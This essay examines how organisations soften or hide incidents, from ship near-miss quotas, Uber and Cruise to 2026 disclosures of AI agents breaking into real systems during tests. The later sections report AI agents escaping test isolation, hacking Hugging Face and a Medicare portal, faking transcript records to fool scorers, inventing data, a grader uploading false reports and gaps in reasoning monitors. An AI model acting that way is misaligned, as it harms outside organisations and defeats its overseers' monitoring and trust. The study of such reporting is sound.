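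The sample is small. Even if it were random, the margin of error on the 53% would be about ten percentage points either way, and officers who chose to answer an online questionnaire may not be typical. The 53% is also the share of officers who have invented reports, which could be very different from the share of reports that are false, because an officer who made up one near miss in twenty years would count towards it. On the other hand, some officers may not have wanted to admit to inventing reports, even in a questionnaire.

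The question about serious near misses is harder to interpret, because officers who disagreed that they would always report one might still report most of them. About 70% said they would always report a serious near miss that nobody else could discover. An officer who cared only about the personal consequences of reporting would have no reason to do this. Saying so in a survey is easier than doing it on a ship, but the result suggests that many people are more honest than the agents in the economic models.

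Officers with more than 20 years at sea invented reports more often than those with 15 to 20 years. Kristić and colleagues did not find out why. Senior officers may have more responsibility for meeting the quota, or they may have learned that nobody checks the reports.

An earlier survey by an overlapping group of researchers had similar results. In *Near-miss Reporting as Seen from Seafarers' Perspective*, Hasanspahić, Frančić and colleagues surveyed 223 seafarers, nearly three-quarters of them Croatian. Almost all thought that crews should report near misses, but only 38.5% reported every one they saw. One respondent guessed that crews invent 80% of reports to fill their quotas, but an assurer shouldn't use one person's guess as an estimate. Only 22% of respondents could give an acceptable definition of a near miss, so some worthless reports may come from confusion rather than dishonesty.

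### Why two tanker crews' records were so incomplete

Interviews with 55 crew members from two Chinese chemical shipping companies help explain how the same ship can have both invented reports and hidden dangers. A researcher sailed on four of the companies' tankers and watched the crews at work.

One company required at least two near-miss reports a month from each ship. It also told crews not to report anything that any ship in the fleet had already reported, because a repeat would suggest they had ignored the earlier warning. Crews soon ran out of new events. A chief officer said that when there was nothing to report, the only option was to imagine something.

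The ban on repeat reports also removed some of the most useful information. If the same valve sticks on six ships, managers need to know about all six, but under this rule they would hear only about the first and might assume the other ships were fine.

Crews had strong reasons not to report real problems. Both companies considered reported problems when setting part of a crew member's pay, and a bad impression could also hurt the chance of promotion. An outside inspector might read the reports and ask why the crew had not fixed the problem. Some officers therefore phoned the manager responsible for their ship to agree on what to report and how before writing anything down.

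On one voyage, the researcher saw crew members climb down into cargo tanks more than ten metres deep to wash them. The air smelled like pesticide, but they wore ordinary yarn gloves and no breathing protection. Nobody reported this to the managers on shore.

The quota did not make it safer for a crew member to admit a real mistake. Crew members could already be penalised for reporting something important, and the quota added a penalty for reporting too little. They could avoid both by inventing a harmless incident. The researcher chose only two companies for detailed study, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is. But they do show why raising a quota may produce more reports without getting crews to report serious incidents.

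### One fleet with four times as many hazard reports

Quotas might still be worthwhile if the extra reports prevented accidents. Bhattacharya tested this with records from a company that operated more than 50 ships. Besides near misses, its crews had to report hazards, meaning anything that might cause harm, such as a slippery step. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota from 30 to 40 a month and offered money to the ship that reported the most:

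| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near-miss reports | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Hazard reports more than quadrupled over the period and incidents fell by about a third. Bhattacharya did not accept these figures as proof that the quota worked, because ships that reported more hazards did not have fewer incidents. The correlation between the two was 0.20 in 2015, 0.08 in 2016 and −0.02 in 2017, and none of these differed significantly from zero. The correlations between near misses and incidents were also not significant. He suggested that incidents might have fallen because the company had replaced eight older ships with five newer ones.

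Bhattacharya's comparison is a useful check, but it can't show that the reports had no benefit. A more dangerous ship has more hazards to report and more incidents. If reporting also prevents some incidents, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. He also compared reports and incidents from the same year, though a report made in December can't prevent an incident that happened in March.

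The company sent the most useful near-miss reports to every ship as safety alerts. If the alerts worked, ships that reported very little would have benefited as much as the others, so a comparison between ships would not show the improvement.

The sample was also small, with 50 ships in each year after Bhattacharya removed those with the most unusual figures. At that size, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit.

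New ships probably don't explain the whole fall in incidents. The fleet had about 100 fewer incidents in 2017 than in 2016. Even if the five new ships had none, the eight old ones would have needed to average more than 12 each in 2016 to account for the difference, but the fleet average was 5.2. Part of the fall may have come from real improvements, whether or not these came from hazard reports. Crews may also have reported fewer of their incidents, since the count depended on their reports.

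So the fleet's records don't settle whether quotas prevent accidents, but they are better evidence that quotas and prizes affect the number of reports. The company wanted two or three near-miss reports a month, or 24 to 36 a year, and the average stayed within that range every year. When it offered a prize for hazard reports but not for near-miss reports, hazard reports rose by 87% in a year and near-miss reports by about 5%.

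Some of the hazard reports were probably a formality. On one ship, a deck cadet, who may have had only a few months' experience at sea, wrote all of the deck department's nearly 40 reports for the month. The ship with the most reports in 2017 sent in 2,279, more than six a day, and had three incidents. In 2015 it had sent in 216 and had four incidents. An assurer who ranked the ship by its hazard reports would have overestimated how much it had changed.

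### Invented incidents at AI companies

There appears to be no documented case of an AI company inventing or provoking an incident so that it had something to report, and none of the assurance schemes described earlier sets a quota.

Invented reports could be easier to detect under a quota for AI incidents. An officer can invent a near miss in a few minutes because a real one often leaves no trace. An AI incident should leave logs, so an auditor who asked for them could catch a company that had made up an incident. Logs would help less if staff had provoked the incident, because the model really would have misbehaved. The auditor would then also need to see what instructions the staff gave the model and why they ran the test.

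## Recording a serious event as a lesser one

An auditor who compares a firm's logs with its incident record may notice an invented or missing event, but will find it harder to notice one that the firm recorded as milder than it was. Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, both did this, and court and regulatory documents describe how in unusual detail. The Cruise case is also direct evidence about an AI company, though one that built cars rather than general-purpose models.

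### Four ways to soften an entry

Suppose an AI agent permanently deletes data belonging to five customers while its developer is testing it on live systems. Each customer loses $30,000. The developer's own rules treat any incident that costs $100,000 or more as serious, so this one, at $150,000, qualifies. The developer can avoid saying so in four ways:

| What the developer does | Entries in the record | Serious entries |
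|---|---|---|
| Reports the event accurately | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses a milder category, such as "service disruption" | 1 | 0 |
| Splits it into five incidents of $30,000 each | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves out the grave part, that the data are gone for good | 1 | 0 |
| Calls the failure a test result and files it elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

Only the last of these lowers the total, so an assurer who looks only for missing entries would overlook the other three. Splitting even raises the total, which benefits the organisation if the assurer gives credit for each small, resolved incident.

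Relabelling can also be cheaper than hiding an event. In the earlier example, a serious incident cost the firm 100 to disclose and 60, on average, to hide. A firm that relabels the incident can later claim it made an honest mistake. If that cuts the extra penalty from 200 to 50, relabelling costs an average of 0.2 × (100 + 50) = 30. But outsiders can see from the entry that something happened. If that makes them twice as likely to discover the truth, the average cost rises back to 60. Relabelling therefore works best when the label stops people from looking further.

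### Uber's bug bounty payment

In 2014 a hacker downloaded sensitive information about tens of thousands of Uber drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, began to investigate the company's data security. Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer the following year and testified to the FTC on November 4, 2016. Ten days later he received an email that led Uber to discover a second breach. Hackers had got into the same storage system in much the same way and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

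According to the rulings in Sullivan's criminal case, which his lawyers reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), he told a member of his staff that the news "can't get out". He asked Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who find and report weaknesses in a company's systems. Uber's programme normally paid at most $10,000, but the company paid these hackers $100,000.

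In return they signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and included a promise that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that he pointed out the promise was false and that Sullivan told him it would stay in.

Uber thus recorded the hack as a milder kind of event and left out the serious part, the download. Anyone who read only the paperwork would have thought the bug bounty programme was working as intended. Describing the hack as research was similar to recording a failure as a test.

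Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach, and Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the stored data were encrypted, though the breach had shown that some were not. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

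A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on June 29, 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

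Sullivan had argued that the agreement authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so he could reasonably believe there was no longer a crime to report. The appeals court answered that access cannot be authorised afterwards, and that an agreement really meant to make the hack lawful would have described it accurately. Dinzeo (2025), in *Former Uber security chief asks US court to rehear data breach cover-up*, reports Sullivan's warning that this reading of the law could make routine cybersecurity work a crime. That worry is reasonable for researchers who stray slightly outside a programme's rules, and the court left open whether such a programme can authorise access in advance. The worry has little bearing on the false promise about the data, because Uber's staff knew about the download.

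The obstruction charge also depended on the FTC's investigation, which was already under way. A company that mislabels an event on a voluntary web page when no investigation is pending may face no such charge.

### Cruise's crash reports

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

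Companies that run such cars must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within a day and again on the tenth day. The report must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's reports of October 3 and October 11 both left out everything the car did after it first stopped, and its report of November 3 was the first to include the dragging.

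Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that, in a criminal settlement that November, the company agreed to a $500,000 fine and accepted responsibility for filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors put the charge on hold for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement. The fines probably mattered less than the suspension of Cruise's driverless permit by California's Department of Motor Vehicles three weeks after the crash. The department accused the company of not telling it about the dragging. Cruise has since closed down, and NHTSA has ended its separate investigation into the cars' safety.

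Cruise had reported the crash on time and in the right category, so a count of its crashes would have been correct. But it left out that the robotaxi's software then moved the car with a person under it. This was the most informative part about Cruise's technology, because the human driver had caused the first collision.

Cruise said it had meant to let a video "speak for itself". An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Staff tried to play the full video in those briefings, but a poor internet connection probably stopped several agencies from seeing all of it. The investigators concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed the company's car for the first collision.

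Some of the evidence supports this account. NHTSA had a copy of the full video before Cruise filed its first written report, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. A company determined to hide the dragging from everyone would be unlikely to have done either. But Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before its car hit the woman, and a bad connection can't explain why a written report eight days later omitted the dragging. In addition, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators.

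SFist (2024), a local news site, quotes NHTSA as saying it discovered the omission in Cruise's written reports by watching a video it had requested from the company. The video is therefore also the best evidence that Cruise was not hiding the dragging from NHTSA.

### Injuries that stay off the log

Uber and Cruise were each dealing with a rare and very damaging event, but employers also relabel ordinary events when a threshold decides what goes into a record. US injury logs, for example, leave out injuries that need only first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips or giving a painkiller at over-the-counter strength counts as first aid, but stitches or the same drug at prescription strength count as medical treatment. One worker's cut can therefore be logged while another's identical cut is left out.

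This gives employers a reason to influence the treatment. Many practitioners in GAO's 2009 survey had been asked to undertreat injuries for this reason. The survey can't show what share of injuries goes unrecorded, because it counts a practitioner who was asked once in years of work the same as one who is asked every week.

An auditor would struggle to catch an employer who changed a worker's care to fit a less serious label, because the log and the medical file would agree. The same could happen with AI incidents if a rule defined severity by the company's response. If an event counted as serious only when staff shut the agent down, they would have a reason to leave it running. A threshold based on what the agent did, or on the harm it caused, would avoid giving them that reason.

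### One AI event in five different records

AI companies have more freedom over labels than employers do, because the field has not settled on its terms. Suppose a developer tells an agent to practise on a copy of a customer's database. The agent finds a password and changes the real database instead. At least five descriptions of this would be accurate:

| Label | What it emphasises | Where the event would probably go |
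|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent did something its developer did not authorise or want | A public list of misalignment cases |
| Security incident | An intruder altered a customer's data | The security team's log, from which an auditor may take a sample |
| Unintended action | Nobody meant this to happen | A company statement |
| Evaluation finding | The developer learned something about the model | Test results published with the model |
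| Bug report | The software has a fault | The engineers' list of repairs |

A problem arises when the developer enters the event only in the record that the auditor doesn't read. Entering it in all five is fine. An auditor who asks for security incidents may never hear of an evaluation finding, even if the developer has published it.

In October 2026, Anthropic used the term "unintended actions" for several episodes, including one in which a model under test submitted incomplete visa applications on a live government website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that this was not a conventional cyber intrusion, so a log of security incidents might well omit it. The term is accurate, but it leaves unclear whether the model broke a limit. There is no sign that Anthropic chose it to hide anything, since the company itself reported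 the episode to the government.

Lawyers have a reason to prefer the milder words, because a written record of harm could help somebody sue the company. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that many companies collect "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, without calling them incidents or harms. McGregor wants companies to share far more, yet even he advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This may well make products safer, but it also lets a company learn from a hundred failures and truthfully tell an auditor that its incident file is almost empty. The auditor should therefore ask for the complaints and bug reports too.

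### The federal definitions of October 2026

Three US agencies have tried to settle part of the vocabulary: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is voluntary. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI.

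An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

An SI control near miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

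The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system causes the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The agent that changed the customer's real database caused a control incident for its developer and a cybersecurity incident for the customer. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

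These definitions make it much harder to dismiss a failure as just a test, because they cover development and evaluation as well as ordinary use. They also include events that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that adopted them could not leave out an escape from a test environment because it was only a test and did no damage.

Organisations can still soften an entry in the other ways. The agencies do not define "significant", and they leave a common severity score to future work. Until then, they advise each organisation to set its own criteria, so two developers could both follow the guidance and score the same event differently. The definition also leaves unclear when a series of similar actions counts as one occurrence or many.

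The exclusion for attackers gives developers another label to choose from. If an agent copies a file because it followed instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. This is sensible, since an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that oversteps on its own. But a developer that can't tell which of the two happened may prefer to blame an attacker.

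A set of NIST slides also proposed different categories, one for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from their misuse or malfunction. If an agent escaped from a test and harmed nobody, that would be a control incident, but it would fit neither category. Ordering an agent to break into a bank is misuse, but it is not a control incident because the agent followed instructions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency still plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, so the terms may change again.

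### Honest disagreement or evasion

Much relabelling is probably innocent. Staff have to record something in the first hours after an event, when they may not know whether an agent misread its instructions, obeyed an attacker or ignored a limit. Even people with plenty of time disagree about which label fits. The staff at the Scottish hospital who overused the most serious label made their own hospital look worse, so they were probably not trying to evade anything.

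The best evidence of motive is what people wrote before they chose the label. In the Uber response team's running document about the breach, Sullivan commented that the event might "play very badly based on previous assertions", referring to what Uber had told the FTC. People who honestly disagree about how to classify an event argue about its facts, but Sullivan's comment was about how others would react to it.

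An assurer can also check whether the firm treated the event as its label implies. Uber called its payment to the hackers a bug bounty, but it paid ten times its usual maximum, and a year later Sullivan still described the hackers as "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive.

Corrections are also informative, because a firm that mislabels an event in good faith should fix the entry when it learns more. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed its first report, but its second report was still incomplete. California then suspended its permit, and Cruise filed a complete report afterwards.

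A single event may still be impossible to judge, but a pattern across many events can help. An assurer could give independent reviewers the raw facts of 50 events, without the firm's labels, and ask them to rate each one. Suppose they disagree with the firm on 12 of them. If the firm's errors are honest and equally likely in either direction, the reviewers should rate about six of the 12 as more serious than the firm did. The chance that they would rate 11 or more as more serious is only about 0.3%. Reviewers also make mistakes, so at least two should agree before a label counts as wrong.

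Patterns can be ambiguous, though. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it added details about its driving system's role to four of them. All four described low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so the company had much less reason to hide anything. Its staff may simply have written poor reports, or they may have been in the habit of playing down what the car had done and kept doing so when a crash was serious.

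For AI developers, a dated test plan would help show whether a failure was really a test. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and its limits. An escape is a finding if escape attempts were part of the plan, but a control incident if the plan required the agent to stay inside, whatever the developer calls it afterwards. If the plan doesn't address escape, people can still disagree in good faith, because the federal definition also covers implicit limits.

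## What AI companies disclosed in 2026, and what others found first

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These cases are the first direct evidence from AI companies on whether firms show small failures and hide serious ones. A company that publishes an incident late may have hidden it or may only just have found it, so the date on which the developer noticed matters as much as the date on which the public heard:

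| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Whom the developer told | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 19–20 | Hugging Face, by July 21 | Hugging Face, July 16 |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | July 24 | The organisations, July 27 | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 targets real people in a British government test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | UK AI Security Institute, August 4 |
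| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts | About two months, including June | Unclear | Unclear | Nightingale Collective, September 4 |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | The agency responsible, September 10 | Australian government, September |
| OpenAI's model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | Unclear | OpenAI, October |
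| Anthropic's model submits visa forms to the US government | May and August | Unclear | The US government, date unclear | Anthropic, October |
| Anthropic's model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip | July | Late September | The police, early October | Anthropic, October |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | Unclear | Almost two months before the public heard | Unclear | Google, after a newspaper asked |

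Outsiders published first in four of the nine cases, and a newspaper's question prompted the disclosure in a fifth. These proportions depend heavily on which cases the table includes, since OpenAI's own page lists 19.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI said that an alert on July 19 led its staff to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and that they connected this activity with the attack the next day. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own.

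OpenAI took about nine days to realise what its agents had done and one more day to disclose it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, stresses that the company worked it out only after Hugging Face had gone public. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also said that OpenAI did not notice for a week. But the alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, so the company might have found the connection even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, though it is unclear how long that would have taken.

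OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, among other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents caused an outage in early July, and the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the message board was.

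OpenAI also admitted that it had not been running the monitors that check models' written reasoning during these tests. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

These admissions make OpenAI look careless, which is a good reason to believe them. They also show that OpenAI didn't disclose several smaller incidents until a large one became public, the reverse of what the prediction suggests. But OpenAI did not yet have a page for small incidents and could expect little credit for disclosing them. And because the victim published first, the breach can't show what OpenAI would have done about a serious incident that nobody else had noticed.

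### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the breach, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in a total of six days at the company. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

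The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they focused mostly on July 7 to July 13. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated the breach. Their work therefore gives good evidence of what the agents did, but much less evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which an assurer would need to judge the company's reporting. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not confirm its claims.

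OpenAI had the right to remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' report. To limit the damage this could do, the investigators stated that, except where noted, they did not think OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe it. Such a statement makes it hard for a company to hide that it has removed something important, even though it can still keep the information itself secret.

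Wijk and colleagues also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they had run. All the examples were small, and the changes were meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. Still, an auditor who relies only on transcripts to check an incident record could miss part of what happened, even if the company has handed over everything it has.

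Anthropic has since agreed to a broader METR investigation of its own incidents. According to Anthropic, the investigation runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and lets employees share confidential information. METR may also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it might find events that the company missed.

### The German wiki

The 17,000 posts on the German wiki became public because outside researchers investigated. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

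OpenAI may have known about the incident for some time. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers saw the agents' activity stop abruptly after visitors connected with known OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had probably found the posts and shut the agents down. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*, a commentary for the insurance trade, claims instead that none of OpenAI's monitoring caught the takeover. If the researchers are right, some employees detected the incident and OpenAI did not report it, which is worse for its reporting share than failing to detect it.

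OpenAI argued in its defence that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web accepts part of this argument, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the categories of the European code that OpenAI has signed. The posts also caused no measurable harm, so this is a better example of a firm keeping quiet about an event it had no category for than of a firm hiding a serious incident.

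### The Medicare portal

On June 19 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age reconstructed the events that followed in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

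Up to 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email passed before OpenAI noticed the break-in, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. OpenAI chose the second, which left a government system with a weakness that the government didn't know about, though OpenAI did.

OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff found it about a day and a half later and took until September 15 to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Australia's procedures therefore added to the delay, though a phone call to a senior official might have avoided most of it.

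Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the Australian government made the breach public and the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. It had told Services Australia that it found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The direct harm was probably small, but a company can't be sure of that before it finishes investigating, so it has a reason to warn the system's owner early.

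### Google's Gemini

Google's case comes closest to a company disclosing a serious incident only because someone else was about to. Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that Google waited almost two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

This does not prove that Google hid the incident from the three companies. It may have told them privately and thought that was enough, and they may have preferred to avoid publicity. An assurer would need to know when each company found out, to judge whether Google was discreet and told them promptly or left them exposed by making them wait two months as well.

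### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI named itself. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations over the internet. It contacted the organisations on July 27 and published on July 30.

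The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The case is especially informative because the victims might never have complained. In terms of the earlier model, outsiders were probably unlikely to discover the incidents, so a firm that cared only about its own costs would have been tempted to stay silent.

Anthropic also had reasons to publish. Once it had warned the victims, any of them could have gone to the press, so keeping quiet in public had become risky. OpenAI had just disclosed something worse, and Anthropic's post listed how its own incidents differed. One difference was that they seemed closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet and the models had been told they had no internet access.

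Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. In a follow-up assessment, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. In July, the company had said that one model got access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the follow-up, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

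Anthropic's first account was therefore too mild, much like the entries that Uber and Cruise softened. But this suggests haste more than evasion, because Anthropic published the account within a week of finding the incidents and then corrected it in public, with no sign that a regulator had forced it to.

The follow-up also revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Preparing for an outside check therefore improved the record before the check began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

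It is less clear whether anyone had seen warning signs before July. Anthropic's first reply to the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, did not address whether its staff or its testing partner had observed odd activity before July 23, and the office asked again in a follow-up letter. OpenAI has answered the equivalent question about Hugging Face, though doing so did some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

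On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed a separate incident in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. When someone other than the developer runs a test, the developer can't decide alone whether the public learns of an incident.

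In October Anthropic disclosed two less technical cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model filed 20 applications with the State Department through a live government website. The department processed none of them. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so punishing slow detection might have shortened it, but punishing slow reporting would have made little difference.

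### OpenAI's procedure and its first cases

OpenAI published its reporting procedure on September 16, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki episode. The procedure has three tracks. The two for simpler cases have targets of six and twelve business days, and the one for complex cases, which generally involve third parties, has no fixed target. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation is complete. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI says it favours transparency when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

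The Medicare breach shows how much the choice of track matters. If the twelve-day target had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to publish by August 28. But the breach involved a third party and would probably have gone on the slowest track, so a four-week delay would not have missed any target. The targets concern publication. Fried and Sabin mention no deadline for warning the owner of an affected system, which is usually more urgent.

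OpenAI released six cases with the procedure, which Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes as the first reports under the new framework. One was the model whose summaries told it to ignore its developer's messages. In the others:

- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
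- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and once in January.
- Agents used an internal store of software as a message board to share answers across separate training tasks.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

These six cases were mostly minor, and none involved a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. They did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had documented it five weeks earlier. The public learned of that breach from the Australian government about a week after hearing about the six cases.

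There was a good reason to hold the Medicare case back, even though doing so looks like the predicted pattern. Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before, and publishing it earlier could have helped attackers. Australian officials were also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI can still be criticised for not warning them in August. If it had, the weakness might have been fixed by the time the six cases came out.

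The later cases fit the pattern less well. Forlini reports that OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added in mid-October as "critical". In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, a model looking up public data gained access to live systems and changed them. Both happened in June, and there is no sign that a victim or reporter forced OpenAI to publish either.

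In another case on the page, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload false reports of its findings. A company that relies on AI graders to notice incidents may therefore have gaps in its record that its staff don't know about.

### Decisions that stay with the company

OpenAI's procedure sets targets for publication, but OpenAI still determines what gets published by deciding which activity to monitor and whether a flagged event counts as misalignment. Before July, it did not monitor the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Whether an event counts as misalignment depends on what the developer authorised and wanted, so the main evidence comes from the developer itself.

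It is unclear when OpenAI starts counting days toward its disclosure targets. It discovered the cryptocurrency payment in September and published it in the week of October 12, more than six business days later. The case may have been on a slower track because the money belonged to somebody else, or OpenAI may count from the end of its review. By contrast, it published the October 6 case within eight business days. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI is meeting its targets without knowing each case's track and starting date.

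The company also chooses the severity label and how much detail to give. It did not name the government website in the hospital data case, which may protect the website's owner but makes the account harder to check. When it brings in outside investigators, it negotiates what they may examine and publish.

Anthropic has promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when, but it will set those criteria itself. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, which would give companies less discretion over their reporting.

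### Candour or exposure

On a favourable reading, the companies were more candid in 2026 than the economic models predict. They disclosed embarrassing events that, at least in the US, no law clearly required them to report. Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, and OpenAI described warnings that its staff had missed. Outsiders might never have found the cryptocurrency payment or the instructions in a model's summaries.

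The less favourable reading, which the dates support, is that the companies disclosed mainly because others had exposed them. Hugging Face published on July 16, OpenAI identified itself five days later, and Anthropic started its review two days after that. In September, the wiki researchers published on the 4th, and OpenAI promised a framework on the 5th and published it with six cases on the 16th. Several of the most serious events became public through a victim, a government, a tester or a reporter, and Australia learned late of a weakness in its own system.

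Both readings fit most of the evidence. A company can start looking only after a public embarrassment and then be honest about what it finds. The prediction that firms knowingly hide serious incidents has weaker support. Proving it would require a serious incident that the company knew about and intended to keep quiet. The Gemini case may be one, but that depends on what Google told the three companies. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took weeks to tell the agency but did so without any publicly known outside pressure. In most of the other cases with known dates, the longest delay came before the developer noticed the problem.

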